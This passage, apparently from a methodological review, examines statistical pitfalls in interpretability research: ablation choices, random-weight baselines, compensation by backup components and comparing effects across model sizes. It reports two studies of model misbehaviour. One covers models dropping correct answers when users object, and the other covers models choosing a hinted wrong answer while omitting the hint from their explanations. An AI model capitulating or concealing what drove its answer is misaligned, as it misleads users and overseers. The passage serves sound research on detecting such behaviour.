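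Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to favour stock phrases. They treat the model's activity during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here *v*₁ is one fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions, and *b* is its overall strength. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for the total activity of its features. In this simplified setting, the penalty shrinks each component by a fixed amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero.

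Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, so the two parts start equally strong. The varied part covers 100 directions, and the fixed amount is 0.3. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The varied part has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, so a component survives only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. Only about 0.04% of the varied part's squared length remains.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest features instead of penalising total activity. But the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable directions of its own beyond the cue, and whether that is true is much of what researchers want to find out. The argument shows how the method could go wrong, but not how often it does.

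Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of three top-ranked features, at twice the feature's maximum activity on reasoning text. They describe the resulting changes as minimal or as degradations. Steering with one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the steering may have left the model unable to answer properly. The effect is large, but steering equally strongly in a random direction might have lowered accuracy as much, and the experiment didn't test this.

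### Large effects from real interventions

An intervention needs many checks before its effect supports even a modest claim, as Huang's copying test in GPT-2 small shows. The first is to confirm that the code changes the intended component. Huang found a misplaced ablation in existing code whose effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct ablation (r = 0.057). Its output would still have looked normal. It ranked all 144 heads and would have given the same wrong ranking on every run, since the model is deterministic. On DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. In both models, the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

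Huang guarded against this mistake with automated tests, which confirm that the intervention zeroes one head's output before the layer mixes the heads, that it leaves every other head's output alone, and that the model's original behaviour returns when the intervention is switched off. An effect size can't replace these tests, because code that damages the wrong part of the model can also produce a large d over many prompts.

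The metric must also be able to change, which is why Huang measured log-probability. GPT-2 small gets all the arithmetic problems wrong, so measuring accuracy would show no differences, and d would be undefined. But the model still gives the right answer a probability of about 0.06% on a typical problem, and that can fall further.

The average drop of 0.412 nats was measured on held-out prompts, which avoids the winner's curse. But the prompts for selection and measurement used the same sentence pattern and the same pool of common words, so the result may not hold for copying in ordinary text.

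Huang's matched controls rule out the possibility that removing any head would have as large an effect. Of the random sets of five heads, 90% had average drops between −0.033 and 0.113 nats. The comparison with heads from the same layers is important because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. Of the same-layer sets, 90% had average drops between 0.001 and 0.098 nats. These controls took no extra model runs, because Huang drew the sets from existing measurements of all 144 heads. The whole analysis took under four minutes on a computer without a graphics processor.

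The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying, even though the model can't do arithmetic. These heads may help with something general, such as processing the first tokens of any prompt. Their effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than their effect on arithmetic, but this difference is within the range for 90% of random sets of heads, −0.130 to 0.163.

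The advantage shrank in the larger rerun, which Huang had committed to running only once and reporting whatever the result. This doesn't prove that the heads are equally important for every task. Huang used only one comparison task, arithmetic, and GPT-2 small always fails at it, so damage to the model may have odd effects there. A task that GPT-2 small does well would be a better comparison. In DistilGPT2, 0.492 of the 0.586-nat drop remained after subtracting the effect on arithmetic, so the same procedure can detect a task-specific effect.

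A cutoff of 0.8 would have missed this difference between the models. The selected heads in GPT-2 small have a paired d of roughly 1.3 on copying, so they would have passed the cutoff whether or not they were specific to copying.

### Zeroing a head or averaging it

Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the effect could come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose an attention head adds about 5 units in some direction on every prompt, varying by only 0.1 units depending on the prompt. Later layers adjusted to those 5 units during training. Zeroing the head removes all of them and may badly disrupt the model, while replacing the head's output with its average removes only the variation. The effect of zeroing could therefore be large even though the head carries almost no information about the prompt.

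The choice between zeroing a component's output and replacing it with its average can reverse a conclusion. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, zeroing one attention head reduced the activity of a feature that detects repeated phrases by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the feature's activity by 7%. A researcher who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that this head drives the feature.

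The head may still contribute to the feature, though, because the average came from prompts that all contained a repetition. If the head sends roughly the same signal whenever it detects one, the average would preserve that signal and the ablation would leave most of the head's contribution intact. A better test would replace the average with the head's output on prompts without a repetition. Agreement between methods is more convincing than a large effect from one of them. In the same experiment, for example, ablating a different head lowered a related feature by about 30% with both methods.

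### Features that match but stay silent

Even a feature that corresponds almost perfectly to something the model represents can have no effect when ablated. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a tiny model in which the right answers were known. It squeezed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders on its activity and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring whether the two pointed the same way or opposite ways. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical.)

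The better autoencoder recovered all 22 features by this standard. But for two of them, the matching unit was never active when the feature was present, even though both cosines were above 0.999. Ablating a unit that is already at zero has exactly zero measured effect.

The tiny model had stored some features in pairs, as opposite directions along one line. The autoencoder learned one unit for each line, and its units can't take negative values, so each unit was active for one feature of the pair and inactive for the other. Better training wouldn't fix this, because a more accurate autoencoder would match the line even more closely.

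Steering gave the opposite result. When Bal forced the silent units on with the correct sign, the missing features' outputs rose about 200 and 310 times as much as other outputs changed on average. A researcher could therefore use such a unit to control the feature but not to monitor it. A rule that accepts either ablation or steering as proof of a causal role would hide this difference.

Bal's figure of up to 77% inert matched features calls for caution because it comes from a deliberately poor autoencoder and includes the best match for each of the 22 features, however bad. Only one of the 17 inert matches met the 0.90 standard. In a rerun, 3 of the 18 features that met it were inert. Bal also checked an autoencoder for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts, using a looser standard of 0.5. Seven concepts met that standard and one of them was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how common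 inert matches are in real models.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A correction for multiple tests would remove the false findings from a random network in the previous section. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a harder case, in which the effects are large and the correction wouldn't help. Using 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained a probe for each layer of BERT to recognise whether a film review was positive. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probe for every layer beat random guessing by a large effect size.

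They then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies, probably because random layers scramble a sentence's words without erasing them, so a probe can still detect a word like "terrible". Information about sentiment is present in the trained model's activity, but the probe's success is no evidence that the model computed it.

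Some findings hold up under this control. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model still beat the random copies, though by much less than they had beaten the original baseline. In another test, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. The model's initial representations of the place names explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more.

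The size of an effect depends on the baseline. The same probe can have a huge effect size compared with guessing and almost none compared with an untrained network, so a cutoff means little unless the researcher states the baseline. Testing against untrained networks takes little compute for small models. Only 20 randomly initialized copies are needed to get a p-value below 0.05, since the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if the trained network beats them all.

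The researchers concede that beating a random network is a low bar. They also suggest narrower comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy. They cite work in which causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks, so studies that intervene on a model still need the comparison with a random network.

### When removing an important part does little

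These problems can make a component look more important than it is. It is also common to underestimate a component's importance, because networks can compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

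One measure of a layer's effect was its direct contribution, calculated by converting its output straight into a score for the model's top answer. The other was the drop in that score when the layer's output was replaced with its output on other prompts. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose whatever they would have used from that layer. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

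McGrath and colleagues then ablated one attention layer at a time and recorded how the direct contributions of later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the top answer than normal, and the late feed-forward layers, which usually lower that answer's score, lowered it less. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was only partial on average.

The compensation in this model can't be explained by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having backups, because the model was trained without it. The detailed examples come from one model that is now old, so they show that compensation can happen but not how strong it is in current models.

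Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. When a researcher ablates it, another head's contribution rises from 0.3 to 1.3, and a later layer that normally subtracts 0.8 subtracts only 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.5. If the standard deviation of the drop across prompts is 1.0, the paired d is 0.5 and the head falls below a cutoff of 0.8, even though its direct contribution was four times the measured drop.

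The small drop is good evidence against the claim that the model needs this head, but it is misleading if the claim is that the head normally helps to produce the answer. A researcher who wants to switch off a harmful behaviour needs to know about the backups, while one who wants to monitor it may only need the head that is normally active.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the smallest example of the problem. A network takes an input of 0 or 1 and has two components, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either component is 1.

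| Input | Intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A and B to 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 |

Ablating either component alone has no effect on any run, so neither would meet any cutoff. Ablating both together removes the behaviour completely. Activation patching also reveals A's role, because copying its activity from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 changes the output.

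In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which components compensate for each other. They could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but testing the roughly 481 million sets of five would be impractical and would produce many false passes. They can run fewer tests by measuring direct contributions, as McGrath and colleagues did, and jointly testing only the components whose contribution rises after an ablation. They can also hold later components at their normal activity during the ablation so that they can't compensate, although this also puts the model in an unnatural state.

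### Which control answers which explanation

Claims about a specific computation need more controls than claims about importance. Quirke's transplant from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt would have looked successful without the control that used the same operation as the target. Quirke also used source prompts that asked for a different operation but had the same answer. If these prompts shift the scores as much, the head may only pass on a familiar answer.

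A failed transplant needs a positive control, which checks that the method can succeed when it should. In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke added a direction already known to carry a task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The method can therefore insert a task into an open prompt, but its failure to override an instruction doesn't prove that a head carries no task information.

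An interval also makes a negative result more useful. In another experiment, Quirke tried to switch the operation inside a longer calculation, and none of 32 answers changed to the intended one. The 95% interval for the true rate reaches 10.9%, so the result rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer, but not a small one.

The table matches each alternative explanation with the control that addresses it most directly. The last two rows concern effects that seem too small.

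| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to words that accompany the behaviour | Insert those words into other text, and insert random words for comparison |
| The code changes the wrong part of the model | Check automatically that only the intended activity changes |
| The component did well by chance during selection | Measure it again on held-out data |
| Damaging any similar component would do as much | Ablate random components from the same layers, or steer equally hard in random directions |
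| The component matters for every task | Measure its effect on other tasks that the model can do |
| The intervention puts the model in an unnatural state | Replace the activity with an average and with activity from other prompts |
| An untrained network would give the same result | Repeat the analysis on copies with random weights |
| A transplant carries general context or a familiar answer | Use source prompts with the same operation as the target, and others with the same answer |
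| Other components compensated for the damage | Measure direct contributions and ablate likely backups together |
| The method or metric can't detect the effect | Use a continuous metric, and test the method on a component with a known effect |

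## Comparing causal verdicts across model sizes

Researchers who have tested a component in a small model often test its counterpart in a larger one. Comparing each effect with a cutoff doesn't test whether the two effects differ. Suppose the component in the small model has a d of 0.9 and its counterpart has a d of 0.5, each with five runs per group. Under a cutoff of 0.8, only the first counts as causal, and a researcher might conclude from this alone that the mechanism disappears with scale.

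### Testing the difference

The evidence that the models differ is the gap between the two values of d, which is 0.4 here. If the two experiments are independent, the standard error of that gap is

$$SE(d_1 - d_2) = \sqrt{SE(d_1)^2 + SE(d_2)^2}$$

The approximate formula from earlier gives standard errors of 0.67 and 0.64 for the two values, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.93 (about 1.1 with the exact formula). Using the approximate figure, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to 2.2, and the p-value is 0.67. The component could matter much more in the small model than in the large one, or the reverse.

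The same interval is not evidence that the models are alike. To claim that size makes no difference, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

With five runs per group, the two values of d would have to differ by about 1.8 to reach p < 0.05. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 would need about 210 runs per group in each model.

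Opposite verdicts are common even when size has no effect. If the true d is 0.5 in both models, the rule with five runs per group gives opposite verdicts about 45% of the time. Testing more sizes can make a chance pattern look more convincing. Suppose a component has a true d of 0.8 in six models of increasing size, so it passes about half the time in each. All six verdicts will agree only about 3% of the time. About 16% of the time, the verdict will change exactly once along the series, so the component will seem to appear or disappear at a particular size.

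A researcher can compare the models more precisely by using the same prompts in both. Suppose that ablating matched heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.40 nats in a small model and 0.28 nats in a large one, over the same 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats in each. If the researcher treats the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.071 nats, and the difference of 0.12 nats is 1.7 standard errors from zero. But the prompts with the largest drops in one model may also have the largest drops in the other. If the correlation between the drops is 0.5, subtracting them prompt by prompt reduces the standard error to 0.05 nats, and the difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

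### Eight models under pressure from users

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in five Qwen2.5 and three Llama models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and a simulated user then objected in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or distress.

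Aamir and Bin Adil found the direction by taking questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and averaging the difference in its internal activity between the two outcomes. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the direction predicted the outcome on questions they had left out. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required at least 0.70.

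The five models below 7B parameters failed and the three larger ones passed. If size had no bearing on which three passed, there would be a 1 in 56 chance of their being the three largest, so this is reasonable evidence of a trend. But the Llama models are not independent, because Meta made the two small ones by cutting down the 8B model and training them to imitate larger ones. The cutoff also exaggerates some differences. Llama-3B failed with 0.655 and Llama-8B passed with 0.710, and neither score has a confidence interval.

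Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction in three of the models and measured how often each switched from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Switches before ablation | Change after ablation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |

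They conclude that the direction plays a causal role in Qwen-7B and that ablating it does nothing in the other two models. They don't test the differences between models, but a reader can roughly test them using the intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points.

The effect in Qwen-7B is 2.7 points larger than in Qwen-1.5B, with a standard error of about 2.7. The interval for this difference runs from 2.6 points smaller to 8.0 points larger, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect differs between the two sizes. The interval for Qwen-1.5B also includes −4.8, the estimate for Qwen-7B.

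Qwen-7B and Llama-8B differ by 6.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 and an interval that excludes zero. The evidence for a difference is therefore stronger between two model families at about the same size than between two sizes in one family. This calculation treats the models as independent, although they answered questions from the same pool. The Llama result is also harder to interpret because the software used for the ablations made Llama-8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, whether or not the direction was ablated, compared with under 1% in the software used for the other experiments.

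Ablating Qwen-14B would have been the most useful further test of whether the effect grows with model size. The original plan called for ablating any model that passed the AUROC requirement, as Qwen-14B did, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the run because of a spending limit. They predict no effect, because Qwen-14B's AUROC of 0.720 is close to Llama-8B's. This prediction relies on a pattern across only three models.

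The study also overturned an earlier result by the same researchers, who had found that in Llama-1B the odds of giving in were four times as high after an emotional objection as after a simple one, the opposite of the pattern in Qwen. The earlier study used one sentence for each type of objection. With five wordings of each, the odds ratio fell to 0.86, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Varying the prompts therefore removed an apparent difference between model families.

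### Why a verdict can change with size

Even when two models clearly differ, the reason may not be that the larger one works differently.

Sometimes the mechanism does seem to change. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Jiang and Zhang used two methods to select heads in Mamba-2 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The two sets hardly overlapped, so the researchers could ablate the heads that only one method had selected and compare the damage to predictions with the damage from ablating the same number of random heads.

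In the 1.3B model, ablating the heads unique to the first method did 1.11 nats less damage than ablating random heads, while ablating those unique to the second did 2.01 nats more. In the 2.7B model, ablating the first group did 0.82 nats more damage than ablating random heads, and ablating the second did 0.16 nats less. The first group's effect relative to random heads therefore differs by 1.93 nats between the models, with a standard error of about 0.17, so the models almost certainly differ in which heads perform this function.

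A second possibility is that larger models spread the same effect over more components. If one head contributes 1.2 nats in a small model and four heads contribute 0.3 nats each in a large one, then with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, d is 2.0 for the first head and 0.5 for each of the others. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that the large model lacks the mechanism. In the older Mamba-1 models, Jiang and Zhang found that ablating the units that respond to the start of a text did 3.76 nats more damage than ablating random units at 130M parameters, but only 2.13 nats more at 2.8B. The first layer accounted for 46% of the effect in the small model and 13% in the large one. They consider this consistent with growing redundancy, and backup components could shrink the measured effect further.

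Large models also have more components to search. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920. Even if no head had any effect, about 41 heads in the small model and 232 in the large one would pass a cutoff of 0.8 by chance, with five runs per group.

The standard deviation in the denominator of d can also differ between models. If ablating a head lowers the log-probability by 0.4 nats in both models, but the standard deviation is 0.4 in one and 0.8 in the other, d is 1.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If the effect and the standard deviation both halve, d and the verdict stay the same, even though the component matters half as much.

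The metric may be near its limit in the larger model, which affects log-probability as well as accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 in both models. If the small model gave the right answer a probability of 0.50, the probability falls to 0.27, and the log-probability drops by 0.62 nats. If the large model gave it 0.98, the probability falls only to 0.95, and the log-probability drops by 0.03 nats. The same change in the logit difference has an effect on log-probability about 18 times smaller in the large model.

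Researchers may also use fewer runs in large models because each run takes more compute. Suppose that a component has a true d of 0.3 in both models, and the researcher does 100 runs per group in the small model but only five in the large one. The component will almost never pass in the small model, but it will pass 24% of the time in the large one. A component with a true d of 1.0 will pass 91% of the time in the small model and 63% in the large one. Using fewer runs in the large model can therefore make an effect seem to emerge with scale if its true value is below the cutoff, or to disappear with scale if its true value is above it.

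A more capable model may also yield fewer usable runs for the same compute. Of the eight models Aamir and Bin Adil studied, Qwen-14B gave in least often, so only 61 questions had both outcomes, compared with 75 for Qwen-7B. They acknowledge that the smaller sample could explain Qwen-14B's lower AUROC.

### When the noise grows with the model

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured how the precision of a steering experiment changes with model size. The experiment used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training and on four kinds of task. For each combination, Xun trained a probe to read the relevant information from the model's activations, added the probe's direction to those activations, and recorded the change in the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor. As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length at the same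 place.

The probes were almost perfect at every model size by step 1,000 of training, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the same directions mostly had no detectable effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions.

If the effects of random directions were normally distributed, about two of the 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, but five did. Four of the five were negative effects in the first 2,000 steps, a cluster that is hard to explain by chance. The fifth was a positive effect in the 12B model at step 8,000 that had disappeared by step 16,000.

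Xun also reports a noise floor for each size, which is the median size of the effects that random directions produce. The last column of this table shows how an effect of 0.01 would compare with it:

| Parameters | Noise floor | An effect of 0.01 as a multiple of the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.00398 | 2.5 |
| 410M | 0.00597 | 1.7 |
| 1B | 0.00619 | 1.6 |
| 2.8B | 0.01179 | 0.8 |
| 6.9B | 0.0286 | 0.3 |
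| 12B | 0.0328 | 0.3 |

Suppose a researcher calls the direction causal whenever its effect is above the noise floor. An effect of 0.01 at every size would pass in the three smallest models and fail in the three largest. The researcher would report that steering stops working between 1B and 2.8B, although the effect is constant. The rule would also be too lenient at every size, since the noise floor is the median effect of random directions and half of them would pass.

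The largest effect in the experiment was 0.016. Xun describes this as at or below the noise floor for the three largest models, but according to the listed values, this is true only of the 6.9B and 12B models. The positive result at 12B is also in question, because that effect was at most 0.016, about half the noise floor for that model size. Unless the noise was much lower at step 8,000, the experiment could not have resolved it. Finding no effect in the largest models is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in the smallest.

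Adding a direction of fixed length can also be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. In the 12B model, the typical activity along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, so a direction of length 1 was about 26 times the typical activity at first but less than half of it by the end. In the cases where steering had no effect, Xun had tried several strengths, which makes it less likely that the intervention was simply too weak.

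In another of Xun's tests, the verdict changed back and forth with model size. Xun had planned to check, for each model, whether an index of developmental milestones fell during training. The answer was unclear at 160M, yes at 410M, unclear at 1B, yes at 2.8B and 6.9B, and unclear again at 12B. The "yes" at 2.8B was narrow, with the upper end of the confidence interval only about six trillionths below zero. Xun had decided in advance to require a majority, and drew no conclusion because the answer was yes for only three of the six models.

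### Setting a separate cutoff for each model

One response to these problems is to set the cutoff separately for each model or layer. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* shows why this can be necessary and how it can predetermine the answer. In the main experiment, the researchers used a fast approximation of causal effect to score every feature in sparse autoencoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the smallest autoencoder (328 of 16,384) counted as causal, and kept this threshold for the larger ones.

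An autoencoder 64 times as wide had 15.6 times as many features that were ever active, but only 4.35 times as many causal ones. This growth in the number of causal features is the ratio in the failed check mentioned earlier, which gave these results at the five thresholds:

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in the number of causal features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.42 |
| 0.3 | 12.26 |
| 1 | 4.35 |
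| 3 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 4.43 |

The researchers attribute the two values above 10 to noise let in by the lower thresholds, which is plausible but doesn't change the result of the check. In another sweep, described in an appendix, the growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.7 for thresholds from a quarter of the original to four times it. That is hard to reconcile with growth of 12.26 at 0.3 times the original threshold, so it is unclear how much the finding depends on the threshold.

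The scores also depended heavily on depth. To rank in the top 2%, a feature needed a score of 0.000227 in layer 1 and 0.0000113 in layer 23, about 20 times lower. Applying the layer 1 threshold to layer 23 would miss most of the features that matter most within that layer. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because effects halfway through a small model may differ greatly in scale from effects halfway through a large one.

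Recalibrating the threshold each time solves this problem but can guarantee equal counts. The researchers found exactly 328 causal features in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B because they defined causal features as the top 2% of 16,384 in each model. The equal counts therefore don't support their description of causal dimensionality as invariant to model scaling. They acknowledge this and offer better evidence. When they applied the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model's scores, 336 features passed, which suggests that the two sets of scores have similar distributions. But this comparison covers one layer in each model and one size of autoencoder for the 9B model. The researchers left a full set of sizes for later because it would take an estimated 24 to 48 hours on a high-end processor.

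### One pass among four models

*What Would Falsify It?* applied its criterion to four models, and only the smallest passed. The criterion compares an effect with the effects of two kinds of control direction. The experiment tested whether a model uses the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. The prompt contained a hint that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made the models much more likely to choose it. The models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, so the study looked for its influence in their internal activity.

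The study found a direction that encoded which option the hint named, then either erased the model's activity along that direction or replaced it with the activity from a prompt with a different hint. It measured the effect on a scale where 1 is the change produced by rewriting the hint itself.

Llama-3.2-1B passed with an effect of 0.00047 in the replacement test, only about 0.05% of the effect of rewriting the hint. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B failed. Qwen3-1.7B had no detectable effect. Qwen3-8B had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of rewriting the hint. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect in the study, 0.0028 from erasing the direction, but a control direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. This effect was still about six times as large as the one with which Llama-3.2-1B passed, although the two came from different interventions.

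The two Llama models differ by about 0.0005 on the replacement test, with a standard error of about 0.0002, so the difference is just distinguishable from zero. It is hard to interpret because the replacement in the 1B model changed the activity far more along the tested direction than along the controls. The same was true in the other three models, which failed anyway, so the imbalance doesn't guarantee a pass. But the 1B model's effect could still come from the size of the change instead of from the information about the hint.

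It would also be odd if only the 1B model used the hint in its explanations, because the hint influenced its answers least. The hint raised the rate of choosing the suggested option by 29.7 percentage points in the 1B model and 63.8 in the 3B model. The direction was about equally easy to find in both models.

The promising estimate mentioned earlier, which did not hold up on new data, came from the same 1B model. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 (interval 0.0003 to 0.0035) on the data used for design choices and −0.0006 (interval −0.0013 to 0.0001) on the held-out test data. The estimates from the two sets of questions differ by 0.0024, about five times the effect that passed on the other test. No published study seems to have used a cutoff in Cohen's d over a few runs and reported opposite verdicts at two sizes, but such cutoffs are rare.

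### The autoencoder can matter more than the size

When the components are sparse autoencoder features, comparing two models also means comparing two autoencoders. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models. They focused on features that respond to a single word, because it is easy to check whether ablating one makes the model less likely to produce that word.

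These features became about ten times rarer as model size increased, falling from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. But they were 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size whose autoencoders were trained by another group with a different method. This gap can't be attributed to the autoencoders alone, because the models, their training data and the number of features also differ.

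A comparison within the same model is more informative. Cho and colleagues tested two families of autoencoder, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, on both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. In each layer, they ablated the single-word features and checked whether the word's logit fell further than when they ablated matched control features:

| Model | Autoencoder family | Layers with a significant effect | Average change in the word's logit, last quarter of layers |
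|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.182 |

With GemmaScope, these features appear to matter about six times as much in the larger model's late layers, but with BatchTopK they appear to matter slightly more in the smaller model. The two models also belong to different generations, so even a consistent difference couldn't be attributed to size alone. Anyone comparing features across sizes should at least repeat the comparison with a second family of autoencoders.

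### When d is 5 or 7

Comparisons of d across model sizes can also mislead when d doesn't measure a causal effect. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares features that each respond to one category of text, such as Python code or German. It describes those in Gemma 2 9B as moderately more selective than those in GPT-2 small, based on the average d values mentioned earlier (7.22 and 5.11).

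Values this high are normal for sparse features and depend heavily on the comparison texts. Suppose a feature has an average activity of 10 on ten German texts, with a standard deviation of 5, and an activity of zero on all other texts. If the researcher compares the German texts with ten others, the pooled standard deviation is 3.5 and d is 2.8. With 200 others, the additional zeros reduce the pooled standard deviation to 1.04 and d rises to 9.6, although the feature itself hasn't changed.

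Selection probably inflates the values further. The post chose features active on many texts in the target category and few outside it, and appears to have calculated d on the same texts. New texts would probably give lower values, though perhaps not by much for features that detect something as distinctive as German.

The ablation results don't show a clear difference between the models either. If the conditions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on mathematics (4 of 12 against 2 of 12) about 64% of the time. On other tasks the figures were 3 of 32 and 4 of 32. These counts don't support the post's suggestion that GPT-2 small is generally easier to steer on mathematics. Mathematics is also an awkward test for this pair, because GPT-2 small could answer none of the original problems and Gemma could answer all of them, so the post added harder ones.

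The type of text and the layer mattered much more than the model. Ablation changed about 58% of GPT-2 small's answers in German and 91% of Gemma's in Spanish, each at its most sensitive layer, but almost none of either model's answers in formal English.

### What stays the same across sizes

Some findings carry over from small models to large ones. An early example is a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues. According to Trott, it followed several circuits through training in Pythia models and found that they developed along similar paths at different model sizes.

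Trott's own study of heads that attend to the previous token is more useful for separating the effect of size from chance, because it includes several trained copies at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott measured the strongest such head in every copy at 16 points in training. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between the curves of two copies was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes.

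These heads also differed consistently with model size, tending to form slightly earlier, strengthen faster and reach a higher peak in larger models. A researcher who applied a fixed cutoff while the heads were forming might find them only in the larger models and conclude that smaller models don't have them. The full curves show that models of all four sizes develop these heads.

Most comparisons across sizes use only one trained copy of each model, including Jiang and Zhang's comparison of Mamba-2 models. They found a clear change between the 1.3B and 2.7B models, which rely on different heads. But two separately trained copies of the 1.3B model might also differ in this way, so testing more prompts can't establish whether size is the cause.

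Training several copies of the model at each size can show whether an effect differs between sizes, but a few copies give only a rough answer. Suppose the effect of ablating a component has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across copies of the same size. With three copies at each of two sizes, the 95% interval for the difference between sizes extends about 0.68 nats on either side of the estimate. With nine copies at each size, this falls to about 0.30 nats.

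## What psychology learned when its findings were repeated

For decades, psychologists relied on small samples and a fixed cutoff of p < 0.05. This was not a cutoff for effect size, but many of the effects they published were also large enough to pass a cutoff of d = 0.8. Psychologists have since repeated hundreds of these published experiments to see how many of the results hold up.

### Three attempts to repeat published studies

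*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports repetitions of 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. The 270 contributors chose one key result from each article, usually from its last experiment. They asked the original authors for materials and comments, and registered their plans publicly before collecting data. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If those effects had all been real and accurately estimated, about 89 repetitions should have reached statistical significance, but only 35 did.

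*Many Labs 2* (2018) covered fewer findings but repeated each one many times. Researchers in 36 countries and territories tested 15,305 people in 125 samples, and tried each of 28 findings on about half of them.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues ran the broadest of the three projects, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, April 2026). They retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from 54 journals in psychology, economics, education and other social sciences. Reviewers checked the plans in advance, and half of the retests had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

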